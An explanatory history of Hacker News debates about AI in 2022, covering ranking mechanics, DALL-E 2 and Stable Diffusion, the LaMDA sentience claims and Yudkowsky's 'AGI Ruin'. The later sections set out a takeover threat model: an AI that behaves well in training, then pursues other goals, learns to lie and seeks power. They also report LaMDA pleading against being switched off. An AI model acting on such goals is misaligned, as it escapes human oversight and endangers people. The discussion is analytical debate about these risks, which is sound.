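# Hacker News in 2022: the AI debates from DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT

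## How Hacker News works, and the AI events of 2022

Hacker News is an American website for sharing and discussing links, read mainly by programmers and people who start technology companies. Users submit a link or a question, and other users vote and comment on it. A submission and its comments are called a thread. Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, opened the site in February 2007 under the name Startup News. Y Combinator, the investment firm he co-founded, owns and funds it.

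In 2022, Hacker News users argued about artificial intelligence in a series of threads that began in April with DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, and ended with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI put online on 30 November. The threads record, in their own words, what some technically literate people thought of these systems before anyone knew how things would turn out. They should be used as evidence with some care, because voters, software and moderators all affect which stories and comments most visitors see.

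In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf (2026) described Hacker News as a site "run by geeks and for geeks" that follows trends in the tech industry, with a fair number of stories about cryptocurrency around 2018. Y Combinator sees the audience similarly. In instructions excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), it tells founders who announce a company on the site to write for "peers" rather than for customers or investors. Under Hacker News' *Guidelines*, anything that "gratifies one's intellectual curiosity" is on topic and most politics is not, which helps explain why an essay on human extinction can appear on the same page as a post about databases.

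Y Combinator funds Hacker News and gets some favours in return. According to the site's *FAQ*, Hacker News carries job advertisements for the firm's startups, gives their launches a place on the front page, and shows founders' names in orange to other Y Combinator alumni. The people who run the site say they are otherwise editorially independent and moderate less when a Y Combinator company is the topic, though outsiders have no good way to check this.

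### How a story reaches the front page

A new submission first appears in a list ordered by time of arrival. Users who like it can add a point by clicking an arrow. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), a study of Hacker News and the much larger site Reddit, users can vote a story up but not down, and a story needs a minimum score to enter the main ranking. The top thirty or so stories in that ranking form the front page, and most visitors don't look beyond it.

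The ranking sets points against age. vigneshwarar, in *HackerNews Ranking Algorithm*, takes the terms of the formula from a comment by Graham and from the FAQ. People usually write it like this:

score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^1.8

P is the number of points and T is the story's age in hours. Subtracting one removes the vote each submitter automatically gives their own story. The exponent, which programmers call gravity, makes the score fall faster than the hours alone would. A story with 101 points after two hours scores 100 / 4^1.8, or about 8.2. A story with 401 points after twelve hours scores about 3.5, so it ranks lower despite having about four times the points. The announcement of the picture generator DALL-E 2 collected 1,820 points in April 2022, but by this formula it would have ranked below a two-hour-old story with 65 points once it was a day old. Most threads stay at the top for a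 day at best, so anyone who wants their comments read has to post early.

A story's actual position can differ from the one the formula gives. When *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) appeared, the software recalculated a story's position when somebody voted for it. Otherwise, it recalculated one of the top fifty stories, chosen at random, every thirty seconds, so a story that had stopped getting votes could stay in the wrong place for many minutes. The FAQ lists larger influences, including "software which demotes overheated discussions", extra weight for or against particular accounts and websites, and direct action by moderators. The demotion software matters for AI because people often get angry when discussing it, and a thread can fall off the front page because its commenters are quarrelling, even if many users still want to read it.

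Users can also push a story down by flagging it, which means reporting that it does not belong on the site. The main moderator, Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, has explained how this works. The flag link appears only for users with at least 31 points of karma, which is roughly the upvotes on a person's posts minus the downvotes. Each flag counts against the story's rank, and with enough flags the software "kills" the story, closing the thread to new comments and hiding it from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts. Other users can bring a dead post back by vouching for it, and moderators sometimes switch off flags they think are unfair.

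All this has made people suspicious. In a Hacker News thread of October 2014, users discussed a blogger's claim that the ranking algorithm penalised stories about social issues. A respondent, writing as one of the people who run the site, denied it and attributed the pattern to user flags and to software that detects groups of people voting for one another. But the respondent admitted that the site penalised stories in a few special cases, to keep copycat and follow-up stories from filling the front page during a big wave of news. Stories about the US National Security Agency had once carried a weak penalty of this kind. The same treatment would keep some stories about a popular AI product off the front page, so front-page counts can understate how many stories people submitted.

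### Comments and moderators

Comments under each story form a tree, with each reply indented beneath the comment it answers. The software ranks comments as it ranks stories, by points relative to age, so a comment that gains votes quickly rises and takes its replies with it. Unlike stories, comments can be downvoted, but only by users with enough karma. Wikipedia's *Hacker News* article gives the threshold as 501. Users can't downvote direct replies to their own comments. Downvoted text fades towards grey. Only a comment's author can see its score, so other readers have to guess it from the comment's position in the thread.

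Threads close to new comments after two weeks. This helps historians, because no one could return to an April 2022 thread in December and add what they had learned from ChatGPT.

Moderators often work by persuasion. The guidelines are mostly about manners. Users should answer the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote, and comment more thoughtfully as a topic becomes more divisive. In a remark that Willison collected, dang called low-quality comments a harder problem than spam, meaning the "lame and/or mean comments by otherwise good users" who do not realise what they are doing.

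In 2022 the moderators also had to deal with generated comments, which are written by a language model but appear under a user's name. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which lets it write and converse; the most capable are called large language models.) In 2025 dang wrote that the site had never allowed such comments, "since long before ChatGPT", but he was still reluctant to add a ban to the formal guidelines. The written rule came in March 2026, and the thread announcing it, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, drew 4,102 points.

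### What a thread can show about opinion

A thread doesn't show what share of the site's users hold a view, because commenters choose themselves. A reader who finds a story mildly interesting but has nothing to add won't appear in the thread, while one who thinks the headline is nonsense may write four paragraphs. Voters are a minority too. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) estimates that only a very small number of daily visitors to social media sites vote. It links this to an old rule of thumb that 1% of people in an online community post, 9% contribute occasionally, and 90% only read.

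The same researchers cast random votes on Reddit posts and comments and found that these votes shifted the scores the items went on to receive, because people vote for what already looks popular. The effect may well be weaker on Hacker News, which hides comment scores, but a comment's position still hints at its popularity. The top comment in a thread therefore depends partly on timing. A decent comment posted in the first half-hour can gather votes and replies while it has little competition, and a better one posted six hours later may land beneath a hundred others.

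Points have a different weakness, which is that they measure attention and not agreement. Users vote for a story because they like it, because they want others to see how bad it is, or because they would like to talk about it. Nor do points track importance very well, as the record for OpenAI shows. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* (2022) lists 24 submissions with at least ten points in that year, including these:

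| Thread | Date (2022) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Dall-E 2 | 6 April | 1,820 |
| DALL·E now available in beta | 20 July | 924 |
| Whisper – open source speech recognition by OpenAI | 21 September | 1,705 |
| DALL·E Now Available Without Waitlist | 28 September | 430 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT: Optimizing language models for dialogue | 30 November | 408 |
| ChatGPT Is Down | 6 December | 33 |

OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the company widely known, earned 408 points, about a quarter as many as a free tool for transcribing speech. Part of the reason may be that a company's announcement competes with other links about the same product. Votes on other ChatGPT threads that week didn't count toward the announcement's score.

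Threads provide much better evidence about arguments than about numbers. A dated comment proves that someone made an argument on a particular day, and the replies show which objections were already circulating and what people had not yet thought of. Handles help a little too, because the guidelines discourage users from routinely creating new accounts and a reader can follow one person across threads. But readers usually can't tell whether someone who claims to be a machine-learning engineer is one.

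### The events of the year

At the start of 2022, AI was still a small part of Hacker News submissions. OpenAI's highest-scoring thread of the first three months, about solving math olympiad problems, reached 203 points.

On 6 April OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions. Most of the year's well-known image systems were diffusion models. *Synthetic Images Everywhere* explains that such a model starts from random noise and selectively removes it over a series of steps until an image is left. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL-E 2 until late September. By then, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022), Google had built a rival called Imagen without opening it to the public, and the research lab Midjourney had opened its own generator to everyone.

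"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, followed on 5 June. The essay lists reasons to expect that AGI, artificial general intelligence, would kill everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky had spent two decades on what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yudkowsky (2022) conceded that the essay was "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and only marginally more dignified than publishing nothing. It has 713 comments on the Alignment Forum, where he posted it for readers who, unlike Hacker News's, mostly knew the subject already.

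Six days later, on 11 June, the Washington Post ran Nitasha Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). The engineer was Blake Lemoine, and the AI was LaMDA, Google's large language model for conversation. Lemoine's group had been testing LaMDA chatbots for hate speech and other toxic output, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, and the work persuaded him that the model was sentient, meaning capable of feelings or experiences. He submitted transcripts of nine conversations as evidence. In one, the chatbot produced statements that it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist. Curtis and Savulescu report in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that the company strongly denied the model had any capacity for sentience. AI researchers were also close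 to unanimous against Lemoine, according to Kahn's *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim ... is ridiculous* (2022).

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model, to the public on 22 August. It had first given the model only to researchers, a stage that its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes as a step towards a public release. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the model differed from DALL-E 2 because "they released the whole thing". In this open release, the company published the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home and modify it. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, used DALL-E 2 on OpenAI's computers and under its rules.

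On 11 November FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy after it could not pay customers who rushed to withdraw their money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The collapse came up in arguments about AI because effective altruists were also major funders of AI safety research.

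On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a large language model from its GPT-3.5 series. Most of what was new was the further training that made it good at conversation. According to OpenAI, human trainers first supplied example dialogues, then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and adjusted the chatbot towards answers that scored well. The company did not expect much of ChatGPT. Willison (2025) recalls that its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced it as "an early demo" and "very much a research release", and that OpenAI nearly didn't release it. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Forbes a few months later.

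## DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion: should image models be restricted or released?

The thread about DALL-E 2 had 510 comments. OpenAI had given access to only a small group of testers, so most commenters had to judge the program from the company's sample pictures, such as one of an astronaut riding a horse, and the accompanying technical paper. They disagreed about whether the program made new pictures or recombined old ones, about OpenAI's restrictions, and about what would happen to illustrators.

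### Does DALL-E 2 create pictures or combine them?

A user called recuter held that DALL-E 2 searches for existing pictures and blends them. This was a reasonable guess, since the program learned what astronauts and horses look like from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and anyone who has seen a skilled Photoshop job could suppose it was finding parts and joining them. Another user, Imnimo, described a quite different process that uses a text embedding, a component called the "prior", and a decoder that makes the picture.

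An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or a picture. DALL-E 2 relies on embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI first published in January 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for captions, which produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained them on batches of pictures with their captions. Four pictures and four captions make sixteen possible pairs, of which four are right. Training adjusts both networks so that the right pairs get similar embeddings and the other twelve don't. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, u and v:

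similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After enough training, a caption gets a high score with pictures it describes, including ones CLIP has never processed.

The caption "An astronaut riding a horse" doesn't specify which way the horse is facing or whether it is on the Moon. The prior determines such details, at least roughly, by generating the embedding of a picture that might match the caption. OpenAI's preferred version of the prior is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. Different noise leads to a different embedding and eventually to a different picture.

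The decoder, which is also a diffusion model, turns that embedding into pixels. To train it, OpenAI added random noise to real pictures and had the network predict the noise, given the noisy picture and the embedding of the original. To make a new picture, the decoder starts from 64 by 64 pixels of pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts, while the embedding steers the result towards an astronaut and a horse. Two more diffusion models then enlarge the picture, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

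OpenAI's paper expresses the process as a product of two probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(picture | caption) = P(picture | embedding, caption) × P(embedding | caption)

The decoder supplies the first term on the right and the prior supplies the second.

Imnimo was right about the mechanism, which never looks up a stored picture. The training pictures affect the output only through the weights, which are far too small to hold a library of them. This is easiest to check with Stable Diffusion, because its makers published the weights. Willison gives the file's size as 4.2 GB. The training data included more than two billion pictures, so that leaves about two bytes per picture, less than the three needed for a single uncompressed colour pixel.

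Still, recuter had a point about copying. In June 2022 OpenAI reported that an early version of DALL-E 2 had sometimes reproduced training pictures almost exactly. Most of these pictures were simple graphics that appeared many times in the data. The company removed near-duplicates, about a quarter of the data, and found no copies when it repeated the test. So a model can memorise a picture without searching for one, and its developers may not know this until they test for it.

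The dispute over whether the program "creates" anything is partly about what the word means. A picture of an astronaut on a horse combines two familiar things, whether a program or a human illustrator makes it. In December, commenters had a similar argument about whether ChatGPT understands anything.

### Responsible limits or protection from bad press?

OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. Its rules barred users from making violent, adult or political images, and it tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people. It admitted new users gradually from a waiting list. Commenters disagreed about whether these measures were responsible or mainly protected OpenAI from bad press.

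The first argument for the limits is that they protect people who never use the program. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic photograph did not agree to any experiment and cannot take the picture back once it has spread. This was already happening with older tools. According to a 2019 estimate, 90% to 95% of deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people) were non-consensual, and about 90% of those showed women. A company that starts with strict rules can relax them when it knows more. A small group of testers will also find failures that its own staff missed before millions of people can exploit them.

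The sceptics could point out that the same rules also blocked a lot of harmless material. DALL-E 2 would not produce a Botticelli painting of Donald Trump, though nobody would mistake one for a news photograph and people have long caricatured politicians. Banning such a picture does more to protect OpenAI from bad publicity than to protect Trump. The waiting list also helped the company by holding down computing costs and making access seem desirable.

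Both accounts of OpenAI's motives can be true, so it makes more sense to judge each rule separately. Blocking realistic faces of real people addressed a serious harm. Banning all political images was much harder to justify as a way to prevent harm, though it was easier to enforce than a rule that allowed satire but not deception.

In September, a few weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI began letting users upload and edit pictures of real faces, saying that its safety system had improved. Later that month it dropped the waiting list. These changes fit either side's account, since OpenAI could have been applying what it learned from a cautious trial or responding to a new free competitor.

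### Would illustrators lose work?

Some commenters expected DALL-E 2 to replace illustrators, while others expected illustrators to use it. Replacement is most plausible for cheap work, such as a picture for the top of a blog post, where the buyer often just wants something adequate the same day. When OpenAI began charging in July, $15 bought enough credits for 460 pictures, or about three cents each. No illustrator can work for that price, so a buyer may choose DALL-E 2 even if they think an illustrator would do better work.

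On the other side, a commission involves more than one attractive picture. A children's book needs the same rabbit on every page. A client may want the rabbit to look to the left but otherwise stay the same, and DALL-E 2 was poor at such revisions. OpenAI's paper described other weaknesses. Asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, the system could mix up the colours, because the embedding did not reliably record which colour belonged to which object. It also misspelled words inside pictures. Somebody had to find and fix these errors, and an illustrator was well placed to do it.

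Stable Diffusion soon strengthened the argument that image models were tools, since it could start from an existing image as well as from text. An artist could supply a rough sketch and have the software develop it. Willison was delighted and compared this to having "an on-demand concept artist". Actual concept artists, the illustrators who design characters and settings for films and games before production begins, had reason to worry.

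The two predictions can both be true. If the software lets one illustrator do the work of three, it is very useful to that illustrator, but there will be less work for the other two unless clients order three times as many pictures.

### What Stability AI released

In April, commenters arguing about restrictions could only guess what would happen if everyone had a good image model. Stable Diffusion was available by the end of August, so they could then argue from what people were doing with it.

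Stability AI built Stable Diffusion with other organizations. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, led the work, with support from EleutherAI and LAION, two groups that make AI models and data openly available. The public release included the weights, the code and a document on the model's limitations. People could also use a hosted version, DreamStudio, without installing anything. Willison (2022) found on the day of the release that DreamStudio was free for the moment, and that its pictures came under CC0, a legal waiver that lets anyone reuse them for any purpose.

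The model itself came with more conditions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Anyone who passes on the model must include the licence, and anyone who builds a service with it must show the licence to customers. The licence also forbids certain harmful uses. Open-source licences do not restrict how people use software, so the model was not strictly open source, though many people called it that.

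Stable Diffusion could run on graphics cards that many people who played video games already owned. Stability AI said the model needed 6.9 GB of memory on the card and recommended cards made by Nvidia. Users soon got it working on other hardware. One user's card, which had only 6 GB, ran out of memory with the standard program but worked with another developer's modified version. Another user made a picture every thirty seconds on an Apple laptop, though an expensive one with 64 GB of memory.

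The model could run at home because of a technique called latent diffusion, which Esser and Rombach had helped to develop. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version with 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, and a separate network then expands the result into a full picture. It also has no prior, so the text part of CLIP converts the caption into numbers that guide the removal of noise directly.

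### Access against misuse

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* contrasted OpenAI's closed trial and paid credits with Stable Diffusion, "arguably the best existing AI art model," which was open to everyone. Supporters of open release could point to the applications developers were already building on it that month. These developers didn't need a company's permission, or have to worry that it would change its prices or decide that their project broke a rule. Outsiders could also study the model and the data behind it, which OpenAI's customers could not do with DALL-E 2.

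An open release gives up nearly all control over misuse. Stability AI included a classifier, switched on by default, that was meant to remove unwanted pictures, but noted that users could "readily" adjust it. Anyone running the code on their own computer could also take it out. The licence still applied, but Stability AI could not see how these people used the model. Some used it to make realistic pornography, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to sharing it.

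Stability AI moved partway towards OpenAI's position in November, when it released Stable Diffusion 2. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce explicit images and pictures of celebrities, and that it no longer responded to requests for pictures in the style of particular artists. The company had removed explicit material from the training data. Fortune explained that the other changes came from the way the new model encoded its data, not from filtering out the artists' work.

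These changes didn't affect the August version, which people had already downloaded and could keep using. The best argument for caution about open release is probably that a company can loosen restrictions that prove too tight in its next update, but can't take back a model it has released. This argument is less persuasive when a rival is about to release something similar anyway, because one company's restraint then only delays the harm.

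### The artists whose work trained the model

LAION assembled Stable Diffusion's training data from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In a sample of more than 12 million of the images, nearly half came from 100 websites. Pinterest supplied the most, and others came from blogs, photo-sharing services and the art site DeviantArt. Willison pointed out that the artists had not consented. Some then found that strangers could imitate their style by putting their names in prompts. Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes, became famous for how many people did this with his name.

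In a Hacker News discussion of how to train an image model from scratch, one commenter offered to put their own photographs under an open licence so that developers could use them. The thread also contained a defence of training on copyrighted work, on the grounds that human artists learn from copyrighted pictures all the time and that art would be poorer if the Impressionists or Cubists had spent their careers in court over who owned the style. Another view in the thread was that a model trained only on openly licensed pictures might work badly at first, but that this was an engineering problem worth solving.

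The comparison with human artists works well for style, since copyright generally protects particular works rather than styles, and painters have always borrowed from one another. It is weaker on scale, because a painter who spends years learning to imitate Rutkowski becomes one more competitor, while Stable Diffusion let anyone with a graphics card produce hundreds of imitations. The comparison also leaves out consent, since an artist who put pictures online for people to look at may not have meant to offer them as material for a commercial product.

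### Two predictions from April

A commenter in the DALL-E 2 thread predicted that OpenAI did not intend to commercialise the program. This was plausible because OpenAI called DALL-E 2 a research project, kept it out of the paid service through which developers used its other models, and told testers not to use the pictures commercially. These trial terms lasted fifteen weeks. On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from the waiting list, began selling credits, and gave users the right to sell the pictures they made. In November it opened DALL-E 2 to developers as a paid service.

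The prediction that open-source developers would catch up within months was much more accurate. Stable Diffusion arrived 138 days after DALL-E 2, was free, and came close enough to it for most purposes. One user who tried the same descriptions on several systems still preferred DALL-E 2 for facial expressions and for scenes with two or more characters. Stable Diffusion could produce excellent photographs, but only if the description did not include too much at once.

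The open-source developers behind Stable Diffusion included university researchers and a company that could pay for a great deal of computing. They also used OpenAI's published version of CLIP to process text. Some of them have continued to release models. Willison records in *25 posts tagged "stable-diffusion"* that Black Forest Labs, a company formed by Stable Diffusion's creators, released another image model in January 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on what people use the model for.

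## LaMDA, "AGI Ruin" and FTX: disputes about machine minds and AI risk

In June 2022, while image models were still in testing, Hacker News users argued about whether an AI system could have feelings and whether a future one might kill everyone. Neither subject was among the month's biggest, and a list of 64 popular stories from that month, each with at least 444 points, includes neither LaMDA nor "AGI Ruin". The AI stories on the list are mostly about products, such as the general release of GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code (789 points and 671 comments). Another AI story, with 616 points, came from a user who had found that the language model GPT-3 could produce their full name.

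LaMDA still started a long argument, with well over a hundred comments on Tiku's article, "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". Someone also submitted a Wall Street Journal report under the title "Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed Its AI System Is a Person".

### Lemoine's evidence and Google's answer

Blake Lemoine's main evidence was an interview he and a colleague conducted with LaMDA. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that they joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts for readability, but never LaMDA's responses. He was more careful in his memo to colleagues than the headlines were. On whether LaMDA was sentient, he wrote, "We can't answer that question definitively at this point", though he wanted Google to take the question seriously.

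Google told Tiku that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. A company spokeswoman, whom Curtis and Savulescu quote, said LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions. Google fired him in July.

Many commenters had reached the spokeswoman's explanation by themselves. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, and Google had trained them mainly by having the model predict text. Such a model builds an answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it:

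P(answer | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × …

If a prompt reads like a conversation with a sentient machine, the most likely continuation is what a sentient machine would say, and the training text includes plenty of science fiction to draw on. Lemoine's prompts read like that. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. At the start of the interview, before any such question, LaMDA had introduced itself as an "automatic language model".

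One commenter suggested leading the chatbot one way in one session and the opposite way in another, to see whether it would go along both times. Tiku's article already described something similar. When she asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said she had never treated it like one, so it gave her the robot she seemed to want. If he was right, LaMDA's statements about itself depended on what the questioner expected, and Lemoine's own interview with it is very weak evidence for his claim.

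A persistent minority still thought the transcript was some evidence of sentience. One of them called it convincing but not definitive because it lacked the giveaways of earlier chatbots, and added that nobody on Hacker News could prove their own sentience through comments either. The best reply was that Lemoine had practised "puppeting" the chatbot and was looking for confirmation instead of flaws. Another commenter was amazed that LaMDA had referred back to the film robot Johnny 5 about fifteen exchanges after Lemoine's colleague mentioned him. But someone pointed out that Lemoine had stitched the sessions together, so readers couldn't know how far apart the two remarks originally were.

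Some people dismissed Lemoine because he was a mystic Christian priest. Others called this religious discrimination, and much of the thread became an argument about whether religion is the opposite of science and whether philosophy is worth anything. Lemoine's faith might help explain why he believed LaMDA was sentient, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

### Can predicting text amount to feeling?

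The objection that Lemoine asked leading questions is about the quality of his evidence. Some commenters went further and argued that a system like LaMDA could not feel anything, because it only calculates which words should come next. One compared it to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a man hidden inside.

A commenter on the other side found "it's just matrix operations" unpersuasive, arguing that brains follow physical rules too and that a big enough computer could in principle simulate those rules, consciousness included. Someone replied that a perfectly simulated rock still can't hit anyone on the head. The response was that consciousness is something a brain does, more like running a program than like being heavy, and that a program on a simulated processor really does run.

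This is an old dispute in philosophy, and the thread did not settle it. Even if the second side is right, that shows only that some program could be conscious. Whether LaMDA was conscious needs a separate argument, and one commenter came close to giving one by listing two things they would want to see first: regular inputs representing the system and its surroundings, and lasting changes in the system as a result. LaMDA had neither in the sense the commenter meant. In the interview it produced a claim to feel lonely after days without conversation, but a model of this kind computes only when somebody sends it a message, so nothing was happening in it during those days that could have been loneliness.

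Commenters suggested many other tests, but most would have measured something other than sentience. Threatening to unplug the machine would at best reveal a survival instinct, and a model trained on human writing will plead for its life if the prompt calls for it. A hostile examiner would test how well the model converses. One person wrote that the transcript gave them a stronger sense of a conscious presence than talking with a relative who had dementia. The relative was certainly sentient, so conversational ability is poor evidence for or against sentience.

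Some people concluded that if enough users believed a chatbot was sentient, society would have to act as if it were. Others thought that whether chatbots were sentient hardly mattered next to the economic effects of software that could do mental work. One of them compared such software to the cotton gin, and someone replied angrily that if the system did have feelings, the commenter was describing "how awesome literal slavery will be".

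### The same chatbot a year earlier

The Hacker News thread about Google's announcement of LaMDA in May 2021 had been much calmer. A commenter who had tried the system wrote that it was "eerie how good it is". They described its answers as coherent but often wrong. When shown that its answers were inconsistent, it produced persuasive defenses, and it evaded attempts to make it say bigoted things. A self-described Google employee wrote that it was harder than expected to push LaMDA into contradicting itself, but that with persistence they got it to agree that the Protoss, a faction in the video game StarCraft, were too powerful.

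These reports seem to conflict with the idea that LaMDA simply went along with its questioner, since it could evidently resist some kinds of pressure. But Google had reason to train it against bigotry, while perhaps nobody thought to train it against claiming to have a soul. Even on StarCraft, it eventually gave way.

In 2021, most commenters discussed manners. In Google's example, a person mentioned starting guitar lessons, and the suggested reply was about somebody's mother and her vintage Martin guitar. Users argued at length over whether this was friendly or self-absorbed, and whether Californians talk that way. A few worried that ordering a humanlike assistant around would teach people bad habits, but the one who mentioned slavery assumed the software wasn't sentient. The questions changed in 2022 because an employee had made a dramatic claim and published a transcript with it.

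### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

One participant in the LaMDA thread thought any debate about rights for AI would be brief. Once bots could match people, they would compete with us and often win, and the question would be "whether they let us have a functioning society". Another replied that competing for a scarce planet was a human idea. An AI with the whole solar system available might wait thousands of years, and would probably keep quiet until then because humans would be dangerous to it.

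Yudkowsky had published "AGI Ruin" only days before. By score, the essay was at most a minor event on Hacker News, so the site's reaction to its argument has to come mainly from threads on related subjects. The essay itself has dozens of numbered points, but the core can be put in five premises:

1. AI can become far more capable than people, and may do so quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, overtook centuries of human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.
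2. A sufficiently capable AI could overpower humanity even if it began with only an internet connection, for instance by persuading or paying people to make things for it in laboratories.
3. Current training methods do not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. It can behave well during training and pursue something else afterwards.
4. Developers can't learn this by trial and error, because the first serious failure with such a system kills everyone.
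5. Holding back doesn't solve the problem. If one developer stops, another will go ahead, and an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to prevent this.

Yudkowsky concluded that, on the current course, everyone would almost certainly die. His near-certainty is the weakest part of the argument. If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, which is a simplification, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or roughly 33%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and reject Yudkowsky's confidence, while still thinking the risk of extinction is unacceptably high.

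Paul Christiano held roughly this position. He had helped develop the method of training models on human rankings, and he ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. On 19 June he replied with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that there was a substantial chance of AI permanently taking control from humanity and that researchers were not on track to prevent it.

His main disagreement was about speed. He expected weaker AI systems to transform research, including alignment research, before any AI could defeat humanity with some exotic technology. This also affects the fourth premise, because developers may still learn from the failures of weaker systems even if they get only one try with a system that could kill everyone. On the fifth, he thought safe AI could reduce the danger in undramatic ways, by helping with research or by demonstrating the risks to people who doubted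 them.

Christiano was also less pessimistic about training. Yudkowsky had compared it to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want and check the results. People have been quite successful at breeding friendly dogs. The real disagreement is over whether this would hold for an animal much cleverer than its breeder, which neither comparison can settle.

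### The objections three years later

By late 2025 Hacker News users were discussing these premises in detail. The thread *Why "everyone dies" gets AGI all wrong* (2025), from 2 November, was about an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. The thread reached 165 comments, and had 89 points after ten hours according to frontpage, an alternative reader for the site.

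The most technical objection was to the first premise. jandrewrogers, who had known both Goertzel and Yudkowsky since the 1990s, argued that efficient learning needs exponentially growing memory. A larger memory takes longer to search because no signal travels faster than light, so in this argument an AI could not improve itself explosively. This may well rule out a perfect learner, but an AI could outperform people without being perfect. Human nerve signals travel at around a millionth of the speed of light, and jandrewrogers accepted that silicon could probably beat brains in some important ways. hunterpayne suggested that every problem has an ideal model size, and that for general intelligence it might be close to the size of the human brain. However, the best size for a given amount of training data grows with the data, so it gives no particular reason to expect a ceiling at the human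 level.

adastra22 considered the idea of a sudden takeoff already refuted, because ChatGPT came out in 2022 and everyone was still alive. Three years of fairly gradual progress do support Christiano's picture over Yudkowsky's. They say much less about what happens once AI can do most AI research, which ChatGPT in 2022 plainly could not.

XorNot disputed the second premise, arguing that an AI in a data centre has few ways to act on the physical world, that technicians still wire humanoid robots by hand, and that an AI that wrecked the world's computers would shut itself down. These points give good reason to think an AI would need human help for some time. But Yudkowsky's scenario already includes such help, and people will do a lot for strangers who email and pay them.

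On the third premise, lukeschlather argued that nobody gets a murderous AI by accident, because its makers would have to train it to lie, to be greedy and to gather power in secret. rafabulsing replied that these behaviors help achieve almost any goal, so a clever enough system would discover them without being taught, as children discover lying. mitthrowaway2 gave the example of a shepherd, who builds fences and kills wolves because he wants to keep his sheep, not because he has an inborn desire to do either.

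Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals. The shepherd example shows why they are likely to arise, but not that training can't restrain them. lukeschlather had also said that a system trained to be honest and helpful would be hard to turn into the opposite by accident. rafabulsing answered that philosophers still disagree about what honesty and goodness require, and that a small error could be disastrous in a very powerful system, though nobody in the thread could say how small.

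Many other commenters were less worried about the AI's goals than about its owners'. A user named roughly pointed out that decent people do harsh things as soldiers or insurance agents, and saw no reason to expect compassion from an AI raised by a corporation. Animats expected competition to put AI in charge of companies, with shareholder value as its goal, and drivebyhooting feared that a handful of firms would control the future. These commenters were concerned with the power AI could hold or give to companies, while those in the LaMDA thread had mostly discussed whether the machine might be a person.

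They also disagreed about how close AGI was. sublinear called existing models "the fanciest magic 8-ball we've made yet". WhyOhWhyQ, a self-described AI hater, already considered Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to be AGI.

### Did the site become more pessimistic?

For an April Fools' project, *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (2026), a Hacker News user called easygenes had an AI model score the site's top posts and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism". In a post that got three points and no comments, easygenes reported that, after more than 300,000 judgments, pessimism was at a record high and had been roughly doubling every year since ChatGPT's release.

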